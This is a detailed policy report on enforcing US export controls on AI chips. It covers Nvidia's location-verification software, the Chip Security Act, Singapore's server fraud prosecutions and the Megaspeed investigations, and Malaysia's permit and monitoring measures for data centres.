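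The requirement also depends on how Nvidia classifies the buyer. The smugglers in the Janford case, who posed as a company with customers in Malaysia and Thailand, might not have counted as a neocloud. Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, what will happen to those that refuse, or whether BIS will get the data outside audits. If BIS must ask for the records, it first needs a reason to suspect the customer.

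Buyers have had mixed reactions. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved. But he complained that customers who had passed proper screening now face another layer of compliance, and worried about "vilifying an entire region". Such companies will probably judge the software by how quickly approvals come. Honest buyers gain if it spares them some paperwork or a long wait for a licence, but it only adds to their compliance work if BIS asks for just as much as before.

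A cloud company might also object to sending Nvidia continuous data on how its servers are running, since that could reveal how much business it has. Nvidia has published the software's code, so customers can inspect what it collects. This also partly addresses Chinese regulators' worries, raised in 2025, about secret controls in the chips, though a suspicious buyer will still have doubts about the hardware.

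### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). It would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central provision of that version. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms and would not have to choose a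 timing test.

| Mechanism | What a good result would show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit or inventory | The machines were in the building on the day | Replicas, if nobody switches them on, or a later move |
| Company attestation | A company has accepted legal responsibility for stating where the chips are | The statement may be false, or rest on a customer's false statement |
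| Timed signal from the chip | A particular chip was near a trusted server at that moment | The chip may have moved a short distance, or someone may have extracted its key |

The attestation in Nvidia's software comes from the chip's hardware, whereas a company attestation is a statement by people. If the Commerce Department accepted company statements alone, the law would add little to the certificates that sellers already collect.

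Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a company could anticipate them and move things beforehand, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. She also thinks a year is far too long given how fast AI is advancing. Her criticism of the audits is persuasive after the Supermicro-linked case. Her criticism of the timing is harder to judge, because a year is the maximum and rushed security software on hundreds of thousands of machines has its own risks.

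Chipmakers have mainly objected that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

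Trade associations also want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that nobody can test the technology at that scale without first deploying it, and that prototypes already work on H100s. The Fund has the stronger argument for a country-level timing test. Nvidia further weakened the industry's position when it made its own version compulsory for some customers. The associations have a better case if they mean that a determined state could defeat the test, because a working prototype does not show how well the test resists attack.

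Security is the other main concern. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original draft did not cover consumer hardware, and it prohibited features that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity or disable it without due process. These limits are a reasonable response to Nvidia's warning about kill switches, but they may not reassure a foreign buyer, who would have to trust the US government to keep to them and Congress not to change them later.

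The bill now looks likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and two other chip bills on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Senate would also have to pass the defence bill, and the president would have to sign it.

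If the one-year deadline survives, the Commerce Department would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement. The March wording covers exports, re-exports and transfers, so the requirement would not apply to a server that is already abroad and stays with the same user. The defence bill deals with remote users separately. According to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld, the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

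## Singapore: the server fraud cases and Megaspeed

US inspectors can visit a data centre in Singapore only with local consent. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". The government still expects companies there to take such controls into account, and it does not condone using Singapore to evade them through fraud or dishonesty.

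Singapore licenses exports of strategic goods under its own law and applies United Nations sanctions, but the US controls on AI chips are unilateral. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong spoke more bluntly on 24 November 2026, telling reporters in Canberra, "We do not enforce America's export controls". He added that he did not want companies to use Singapore as a conduit for evading them (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

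A Singapore trader who openly told an American server maker that the machines were for a company in Beijing would probably break no Singapore law. But the server maker would be liable under US law for the sale, so sellers like it ask about end users, and it would refuse this order. The trader therefore has a reason to lie, and lying to obtain goods can be fraud in Singapore. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison for each charge, the same as for a wilful breach of US export controls.

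This approach depends on finding that the buyer lied to the seller. If the seller never asks who will use the servers, or the buyer answers truthfully and later changes its plans, Singapore's police may have no fraud to investigate.

### The raids of February 2025

Singapore was under American pressure when the investigation began. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a strikingly good AI model, US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter. They wanted strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

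Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told Singapore's Parliament the next month that products Nvidia sold to Singapore and physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. Nvidia billed other sales to companies in Singapore without sending the goods there. Tan answered those who had mistaken Nvidia's billing figures for shipments, but his figure was less informative about servers, because it might not include a sale by Dell or Supermicro to a Singapore company.

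On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). They were investigating 22 individuals and companies.

K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, explained the case to journalists on 3 March. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records that an anonymous tip-off had prompted the investigation and that the United States had made no request. Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Shanmugam did not know whether the servers had stayed there. He assessed that they might contain Nvidia chips but did not confirm it.

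### What the defendants allegedly told the server makers

By July 2026 prosecutors had charged four people and four companies. They charged a fifth person and two more companies on 13 November, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026).

| Defendants | Main allegation | Other charges against the individuals |
|---|---|---|
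| Alan Wei, Jenny Lim and Aaron Woon, managers of Aperia International, and three Aperia companies | They told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers | Money laundering |
| Li Ming and Luxuriate Your Life, a company Li allegedly controlled | Li told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out, and that Li was its employee | Fraudulent trading, helping someone get into another company's bank account, and helping a director neglect his duties |
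| Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | The companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International, which Shi had reason to believe were the proceeds of fraud | None reported |

The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) gives the details of the first two groups. The alleged statements by Aperia's managers began in November 2023, when the US licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in third countries took effect. From then on, an honest answer about the end user could stop a sale to a buyer in Singapore.

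Some of the wording in the charges comes from export paperwork. According to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, the charge sheets refer to a promise not to transfer the goods to anyone but the "authorised ultimate consignee" of end users. Breaking such a promise to a supplier is not a crime under Singapore's export rules, but making it dishonestly can be fraud.

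Li's alleged story is different because it openly involved other users. A small company that buys servers and leases them out is a believable customer. Even if the story had been true, Supermicro would still have had to ask who was leasing the machines.

Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). If that sum covered the same 917 servers, the average price was about $425,000, which is typical of a server with eight advanced chips. At eight chips each, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips. The typical price suggests that the two figures describe the same servers, but they may cover different transactions.

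Police accuse Wei of putting about S$38 million (US$29 million) in criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million, and they have barred its sale. The US$29 million would be about 7.5 per cent of the value of the transactions, a large margin for reselling servers.

No one has been convicted so far. Wei faces 11 charges, according to Alkhatib (2026) in *Nvidia chips case*. He pleaded not guilty on 6 July 2026, and his lawyer called the accusations wrong. Сизов (2026) reports in *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia* that the court raised Wei's bail to more than S$1.2 million. Lim, Woon and Li had not entered pleas at the start of July, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money*. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the three server makers of wrongdoing, and the server makers are the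 victims in the fraud charges.

### Two investigations of Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power and has been an Nvidia partner. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, was its chief executive until the investigations. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports an allegation that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries in the region. That would be three times the purchases in the Supermicro-linked case in New York. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

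Singapore and the United States published accounts of their investigations in November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia. According to The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of ties to Chinese espionage. Beijing denies the espionage allegations. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry issued its account on the day of the resignation, and the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement four days later.

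| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department begins to investigate Megaspeed over possible export violations | United States |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin to investigate Megaspeed and other companies over possible false declarations | Singapore |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | United States |
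| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | United States |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS agents check Megaspeed's premises, and Singapore's police interview Alice Huang | Both, though only Singapore gives the day |
| 7 July 2025 | Singapore asks US authorities to help get Supermicro to cooperate | Singapore |
| From September 2025 | Singapore repeats the request to the Justice Department and the FBI | Singapore |
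| February 2026 | Singapore's police find too little evidence against Alice Huang over the declarations | Singapore |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List | United States |

The request to Nvidia covered indirect sales, such as chips inside other companies' servers. Nvidia's records could show BIS how many chips Nvidia believed had gone to Megaspeed, but not necessarily where the servers were. The US departments did not say why Nvidia put Megaspeed on the list, or whether it did so before or after the visit.

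On the day of the visit, Singapore's police took Alice Huang's passport so that she would remain available, and they kept it for eight months. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that the evidence did not establish that she had committed any offence over Megaspeed's declarations.

The police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. She got her passport on 26 February and left the same day.

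Lying to the police is an offence in Singapore, so a prosecution on that ground was at least possible. The ministry responded that other cases had ended similarly. But her departure hampered an ongoing investigation into Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since it began.

### Where the two accounts differ

Singapore says it learned of the US interest in Megaspeed only through the visit of 24 June 2025. The US investigation had started the year before, so for about four months Singapore was investigating the same company as the US without knowing it. In March, Shanmugam had publicly offered to support any US investigation if the servers contained controlled chips. He had not named Megaspeed, and American investigators may not have known that his police were looking at it. They may also have wanted to keep their suspicions secret.

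The governments describe the visit differently. The US departments called it an enforcement action that BIS agents carried out "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials". Singapore's ministry called it a voluntary check by BIS and described the police interview as part of Singapore's own investigation.

Each description suits the government that gave it. If the check was voluntary, as Singapore says, Megaspeed could have refused it, and no foreign agent used police powers on Singapore's soil. The Americans were responding to press reports that their investigation had stalled, and calling the visit a joint enforcement action made the investigation look active. It is also hard to see how Singapore's officers could have taken part in the visit if that was how they first learned of American interest, unless BIS gave them very short notice or the ministry counts the preparations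 as part of the check.

The two chronologies also differ after the visit. The US departments wrote that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, relays American press reports that the Commerce Department's work stopped or moved elsewhere after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025. 吳 reads the joint statement as a rebuttal, but it is a weak one. The departments listed no dated step in their investigation after June 2025, so although they may have kept working throughout, their chronology doesn't establish it.

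Neither government has disclosed what the inspectors found. On 24 November 2026, 17 months after the visit, the prime minister said Singapore was still working with the Americans to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips.

### Why neither state could prove the case alone

According to Singapore's ministry, companies under investigation bought servers from abroad and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without selling them on the Singapore market. The police were trying to find out whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared.

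| Stage | Useful records | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|
| Sale by an American server maker | Orders, end-user statements, serial numbers, types of chip | US authorities |
| Purchase and export in Singapore | Customs declarations, accounts, bank transfers, messages | Singapore's police |
| Arrival in Malaysia | Import papers, warehouse and data centre records, any papers for re-export | Malaysian authorities |
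| A possible further destination | Delivery records and the machines themselves | The authorities there |

Suppose a Singapore company declares that 100 servers are for a data centre in Johor, and 50 of them turn up in China. The police have the declaration, but they need serial numbers from the server maker to show that the servers in China are the ones it declared, and Malaysian records to show when and how they left Johor. The company can still argue that it meant to use all 100 in Johor and sold half of them when a tenant cancelled. A message sent to a Chinese buyer before the declaration would defeat that argument, but it may be on a phone that has never been in Singapore.

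US prosecutors start with different evidence but have a similar gap. They can subpoena an American supplier's files, but for a criminal conviction they must also prove that particular people knew the servers were going to a forbidden place or user. Those people, their bank accounts and their messages may all be in Asia. If the machines are in China, neither government can expect much help there because of China's restrictions on disclosure.

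Shanmugam made the same point in March 2025. He said Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information because "we have no visibility beyond our borders". He thought Singapore's laws were adequate but hard to enforce along an international chain. Malaysia announced its own checks on re-exports in November 2026.

The Aperia prosecutions avoid part of this difficulty. The defendants allegedly told suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. If prosecutors can prove that Aperia was already planning to sell the machines to other companies, the statement was false wherever the servers ended up. Much of the evidence of that plan should be in Singapore. In Megaspeed's case, the suspected false declarations concern the servers' destination, so police need evidence from abroad.

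Neither government's account rules out the possibility that Chinese customers rented Megaspeed's chips while the servers stayed in Malaysia. In that case, a declaration that the servers were going to Malaysia would have been true. Such rentals were generally outside US export controls at the time, though the original sale would have needed a licence if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent.

However, Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary there in 2026, at the FBI's request, and found unused server racks with no AI chips in them. This suggests that the chips were never installed at that site. It does not show where they went, and Megaspeed may have kept them elsewhere.

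### The complaint about American help

Singapore's complaint is narrower than some of the headlines about it. It concerns one supplier, Supermicro, and the ministry did not claim that US authorities had refused everything. Singapore's police wanted information about the company, which they considered relevant to the route the servers took. The ministry wrote that Supermicro gave limited cooperation, and that Singapore's repeated requests to US authorities had so far brought "limited information or assistance in respect of the company". "We did ask for some information," the prime minister said. "Not all of it was forthcoming."

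Supermicro has evidently claimed that it cooperated, since *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026) contrasts that claim with the ministry's statement. The company is an alleged victim of fraud in Singapore, but in New York prosecutors have charged its co-founder and a grand jury has subpoenaed it. A company in that position will usually let its lawyers decide what to give a foreign police force. Singapore's police can demand records from Supermicro's office there, but the company's most useful files may be in California.

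The US government has barely replied in public. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports how three agencies responded to questions about the complaint. The State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department referred to its March announcement of charges against the co-founder and two others. In their joint statement two days later, the Commerce and Justice departments praised their own record, citing 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They did not mention Supermicro or Singapore's requests.

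There are legitimate reasons for this silence. Prosecutors preparing a trial avoid sharing evidence that could reach the defence or other suspects, and the suspicion of espionage would have made officials more cautious. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, speaking in California on 16 November, declined to speculate about the Justice Department or the FBI but acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for providing or withholding information.

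Singapore let the best-known suspect leave, as the Americans could also point out. By then, though, its police had been asking for help with Supermicro for more than seven months, and they closed that part of the case for lack of evidence. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the missing records would have changed the result.

The complaint became stronger on 16 November, when BIS released the remote-access rule, which warns governments that tolerate evasion. If a government must catch smugglers to prove its diligence, it has a fair claim to the evidence it needs, or at least to an explanation of why it can't have it.

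### Formal and informal ways to share evidence

Police forces often help each other informally by passing on leads, comparing names and asking companies to cooperate. This is quick, but neither side has to respond, and a court may not accept the material as evidence.

The formal way to get evidence from another country is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect it using its own courts or police. The Attorney-General's Chambers handles these requests in Singapore, and the Justice Department handles them in the United States. The two countries have long had an agreement on drug trafficking cases but have no general treaty, though they can help each other without one. A US judge can order a company to produce documents for a foreign criminal investigation if the Justice Department applies for the order. Singapore can help any country that promises comparable help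 in return.

Both countries have also joined the United Nations convention against organised crime, which provides for such assistance in serious crimes involving organised groups. It defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and Singapore's fraud charges easily meet that requirement.

Singapore generally helps with US requests only if the conduct would also be a crime under its own law. A request about an unlicensed export to China might therefore fail, but a request about the same sale could succeed if the US described it as fraud on an American supplier. Singapore bases its own prosecutions on the same distinction between export violations and fraud.

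The ministry wrote that prosecutors from the Attorney-General's Chambers joined the police in raising Supermicro with US authorities in July 2025. It did not specify whether they formally requested documents or only asked US authorities to speak to the company on Singapore's behalf. A long delay would be a more serious failure of reciprocity if the request was formal; if not, Singapore could still make a formal one.

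Grand jury secrecy might also hinder a formal request, because US rules restrict what prosecutors may disclose about grand jury proceedings. A judge can make an exception for a foreign criminal investigation, but the Justice Department would have to ask for one, and it may be reluctant to do so before the New York trial in March 2027.

### Blacklisting, new talks and the November rule

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and the six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 without waiting for a conviction, citing the danger that advanced computing technology would reach unauthorised users. A listing requires only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. Wong Pei Ting locates two of the six companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand, although one of the three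 in Malaysia, PT Megaspeed International, has an Indonesian form of company name.

The listing may have little practical effect on Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. It matters more for other suppliers and for spare parts and software. It also stops Megaspeed from ordering through one of the six, but it doesn't bring back any chips that have already gone to China.

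Singapore did not follow with charges. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying there had been "no basis for further prosecution" of Alice Huang, while the investigation of the company under Singapore law continued. The US blacklisting and Singapore's decision not to prosecute are compatible, since a risk that justifies cutting off a customer can fall well short of proof of a crime.

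Talks between the governments had resumed at a higher level by then. During a visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November, Teo met Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state. They discussed the facts of the Megaspeed case and agreed to keep communicating about it. Neither side disclosed what the two had said or what would follow. The State Department's account of the meeting emphasised cooperation in 2027, when Singapore will chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

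On 24 November the prime minister went further and said Singapore was working on a way to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement". This is consistent with Singapore's legal position, because its police would not be enforcing American rules. American enforcement could be limited to BIS refusing licences at home, using export declarations passed on by Singapore's customs service. It could also include regular visits by BIS agents to data centres in Singapore, in which case the government would have to decide whether companies could still refuse them, as Megaspeed apparently could in June 2025.

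Singapore's public response to the November rule has been restrained. Two ministries said jointly that they were studying it carefully and consulting the affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). A government spokesperson defended Singapore as "a trusted international business hub". Teo said officials also wanted to know how Singapore could help legitimate businesses keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure.

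The rule does not apply to American-owned buyers, which puts Singapore's own companies at a disadvantage. The ministries did not publicly dispute that disadvantage. According to Teo, about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore.

The rule's effect on a company that only houses other people's machines depends on who receives the chips. Digital Realty, an American data centre company with buildings in Singapore, may have both American and local tenants, and only deliveries to the American ones would normally not need a licence. Serene Nah, who runs its Asia-Pacific business, was not ready to draw conclusions the day after the announcement. "It's still an interim rule," Nah told a meeting in Singapore.

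## Malaysia and the other countries named in the US rule

The servers in Singapore's fraud cases went on to Malaysia, where data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021. The Malaysian government has little of the information that the US government wants about these data centres. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that companies need no licence to import AI chips and that data centres do not have to disclose their end users. Since July 2025, however, companies have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of the country.

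People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the "China-linked" share of Southeast Asian capacity at 32 to 63 per cent, a range that may count Chinese owners as well as Chinese tenants. Such figures will remain guesses as long as data centres need not disclose who their users are.

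The Chinese share, half of 1.4 gigawatts, is 700 megawatts. Much of that probably runs ordinary servers rather than AI chips. But BIS's new threshold for Chinese customers equals only about 0.6 megawatts of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If 1 per cent of the Chinese share ran on GB300s, that would be 7 megawatts, about twelve times the threshold, though spread over several data centres.

### The permit for chips that leave

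The permit is based on the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which Malaysia passed mainly to control goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Companies need a permit to export, tranship or carry through Malaysia anything on the Act's list of strategic items. The Act's "catch-all" section covers goods that are not on the list. An exporter that knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse such goods must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them.

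In July 2025, after pressure from Washington, the trade ministry invoked the catch-all section for AI chips. It announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips now needed a permit, and that it was considering adding the chips to the list. A company applying for a permit under the Act describes the goods and supplies a statement from the foreign end user on how it will use them. Malaysian officials learn who is supposed to receive the chips abroad, but they rely on the exporter's papers for this, much as BIS does.

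The legal basis looks weaker than the announcement suggests. The catch-all section covers "restricted activity", which the Act defines in terms of weapons of mass destruction. A company that sent H100s to a Chinese online shop could argue that it had not suspected any link to such weapons. Adding the chips to the list would remove this defence, because listed goods need a permit regardless of what the exporter suspects.

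The word "American" could also cause trouble in court. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and other companies assemble the servers in several countries, so customs papers may list a country of origin other than the United States. The ministry presumably meant chips that fall under US export controls.

A bigger weakness is that Malaysia doesn't count AI chips when they arrive. Suppose a data centre in Johor imports 300 servers and secretly sells 50 of them to a buyer in Shenzhen, declaring them as ordinary computers. Officials could discover this later by comparing the number of AI servers imported with the number still in the building, but import declarations often put AI servers in the same category as other computers.

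The table shows what Malaysian officials can learn at each stage, and what they might learn under a law the government is considering.

| Stage | Present requirement | What the proposed law might add |
|---|---|---|
| A company plans a data centre | Investment approval | The operator's name and the location |
| Chips enter Malaysia | An ordinary customs declaration, but no licence | The number of AI chips |
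| A customer rents the chips | No duty to name the customer | Nothing announced |
| Chips leave Malaysia | A permit, for American AI chips | Nothing announced |

A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor over a network takes nothing out of Malaysia, so it needs no permit.

### Investigations and a missing request

In November 2026 Malaysian officials gave different accounts of whether anyone was investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said nobody was, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Two days later he said that if such companies bought chips for use in their own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate them.

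The ministry then clarified on 13 November that it had not cleared Megaspeed or its subsidiary. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but only as part of their regular monitoring. By 19 November, Reuters had reported that Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, and the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, had said that police had been looking into alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025. Perhaps the police and the trade ministry were each describing their own work, but a foreign investigator would still have had trouble working out which agency to contact.

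Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about the matter, and promised to collaborate. Singapore's home affairs minister had said in March 2025 that his government had asked Malaysia for information about the servers in its fraud case. Both statements can be true if Singapore asked informally, or if Anwar was referring only to Megaspeed. Either country could have made a formal request, since Malaysia has a legal assistance treaty with the United States and is party to a regional one with Singapore.

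Johari used the absence of evidence from abroad to explain the government's caution. "If they re-export, we want to know who", he said on 18 November, asking for the manifests that the companies had submitted. "We cannot simply accuse." That is a fair standard for bringing charges, but a poor reason to delay checking Malaysia's own customs records. The ministry had in fact started checking with customs whether companies had re-exported any of the chips they brought into Malaysia and, if so, whether they had done it lawfully. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told Parliament on 19 November that the review would also cover chips routed through the country.

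The review may find re-exports that broke no Malaysian export rule. Before July 2025, a company could generally send AI chips out of Malaysia without a permit unless it suspected a weapons-related use. American prosecutors say the busiest weeks of the Supermicro-linked diversion were in April and May 2025. If any of the servers diverted in those weeks passed through Malaysia, Malaysian prosecutors might have to rely on charges of false customs declaration or fraud, as prosecutors in Singapore have done.

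A review of re-exports could also miss the most important business. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. If so, a Chinese company may have used at least some of the chips while they stayed in Johor. Johari's doubt about the law would then be well founded, because Malaysia neither prohibited that service nor required anyone to report it.

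### Advice to comply

Malaysia told data centres to comply with the November rule. Johari said on 18 November that they should do so because the United States regards the chips as strategic assets, and that the rule would give investors "clear direction". AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) adds that Johari expected closer checks on companies with customers from outside the United States.

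The minister also wanted Washington to explain the rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysian officials approached the US embassy and trade representatives, asking in particular about licensing and about data centre services to third parties. Most of the rule's difficulties concern these services. An operator in Johor needs to know how far down a chain of resellers it must look for Chinese customers, and whether it must add those customers together.

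The government planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects only after Washington had officially communicated the requirements, although the rule was already public and about to take effect. An operator with large Chinese tenants needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them, so waiting for the notice would be unwise.

On 24 November, after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry gave much more specific advice. It told the Malaysian Investment Development Authority to warn every data centre operator not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes beyond the US measure in one respect, because an Entity List entry restricts the supply of goods, software and technology that fall under the EAR, and leasing an empty room to a listed company is not in itself such a supply.

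The ministry also corrected the BIS list, which had placed three of the seven companies in Malaysia. The ministry recognised only two, Speedmatrix and MSFusion. The third, PT Megaspeed International, is the Indonesian subsidiary, and the investment authority had no record of it as an operator or tenant in Malaysia.

Malaysia's advice about the seven companies isn't legally binding. The ministry threatened action only against those who had "contravened any laws", and no Malaysian law is known to require a data centre to avoid a company because it is on an American list. But a data centre that ignores the advice could endanger its chip supply, so most will probably follow it.

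### The monitoring law under study

On 12 November Johari announced the government was considering a law to let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and how many AI chips they were importing. Johari wanted to ensure that importers used restricted chips in Malaysia and did not re-export them.

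A count of chips at each site would make the exit permit far more useful. If a company had declared 2,400 H100s and inspectors found 2,000, the company would have to produce a permit for the other 400 or explain where they were. Malaysian officials could also inspect the sites without the negotiations that a BIS inspector needs.

Most of Malaysia's planned capacity is not yet in use, so this is a good time to begin counting. Only 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating in November. Johari puts the maximum electricity demand of all 117 at about 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times Teoh's figure of 1,400 megawatts for present capacity, though some of the projects will never reach full size. A law that applied only to new applicants, however, would leave out the data centres where Chinese companies are renting chips today.

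Johari's list of disclosures does not include tenants. Monitoring the "use" of chips could in principle extend to the people who use them, but Johari described the aim as preventing re-export. A law with this aim would suit a government that wants to stop smuggling and keep its Chinese customers. It would give the United States better information about hardware, but data centres and their suppliers would be left to answer the question BIS asked in November 2026 about how much computing power Chinese companies receive.

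Malaysia would also have to decide whether to share the records. Parliament could let the ministry pass chip counts to BIS automatically, or only in response to a formal request. Operators will care because the size and timing of chip deliveries reveal a lot about a company's plans.

### Banks and suppliers pull back

Lenders reacted before BIS had published anything. Banking executives told Teoh in mid-November that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. One said that a data centre that cannot import chips has no computing power to sell, and that no lender would finance a company under US investigation.

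General Prohibition Ten gives banks a legal reason for such caution, but the commercial reason may matter more. A data centre that loses its main Chinese tenant may not be able to repay its loan, even if no one has broken the law. YTL Power, the listed company that includes YTL's data centre business, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit (about $1.35 billion), within a week as investors tried to estimate how much of its business depended on Megaspeed.

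*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, as saying that money was still in the market but had become "more selective". Tan thought that projects might struggle to raise money if they relied mostly on Chinese tenants or could not show how they would meet the American requirements. A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian project thought that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity might never appear. The source said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, and had set aside half of the capacity for Chinese clients.

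Some of the slowdown has causes other than US policy. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) describes an industry that already faced questions over financing and returns. Approvals may also have fallen before the scandal at Nvidia. Official figures show that Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data centre investment in the first half of 2026 and 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months. If the two figures cover the same kinds of project, approvals fell from an average of about 48 billion ringgit a quarter in the first half to about 28 billion between July and September.

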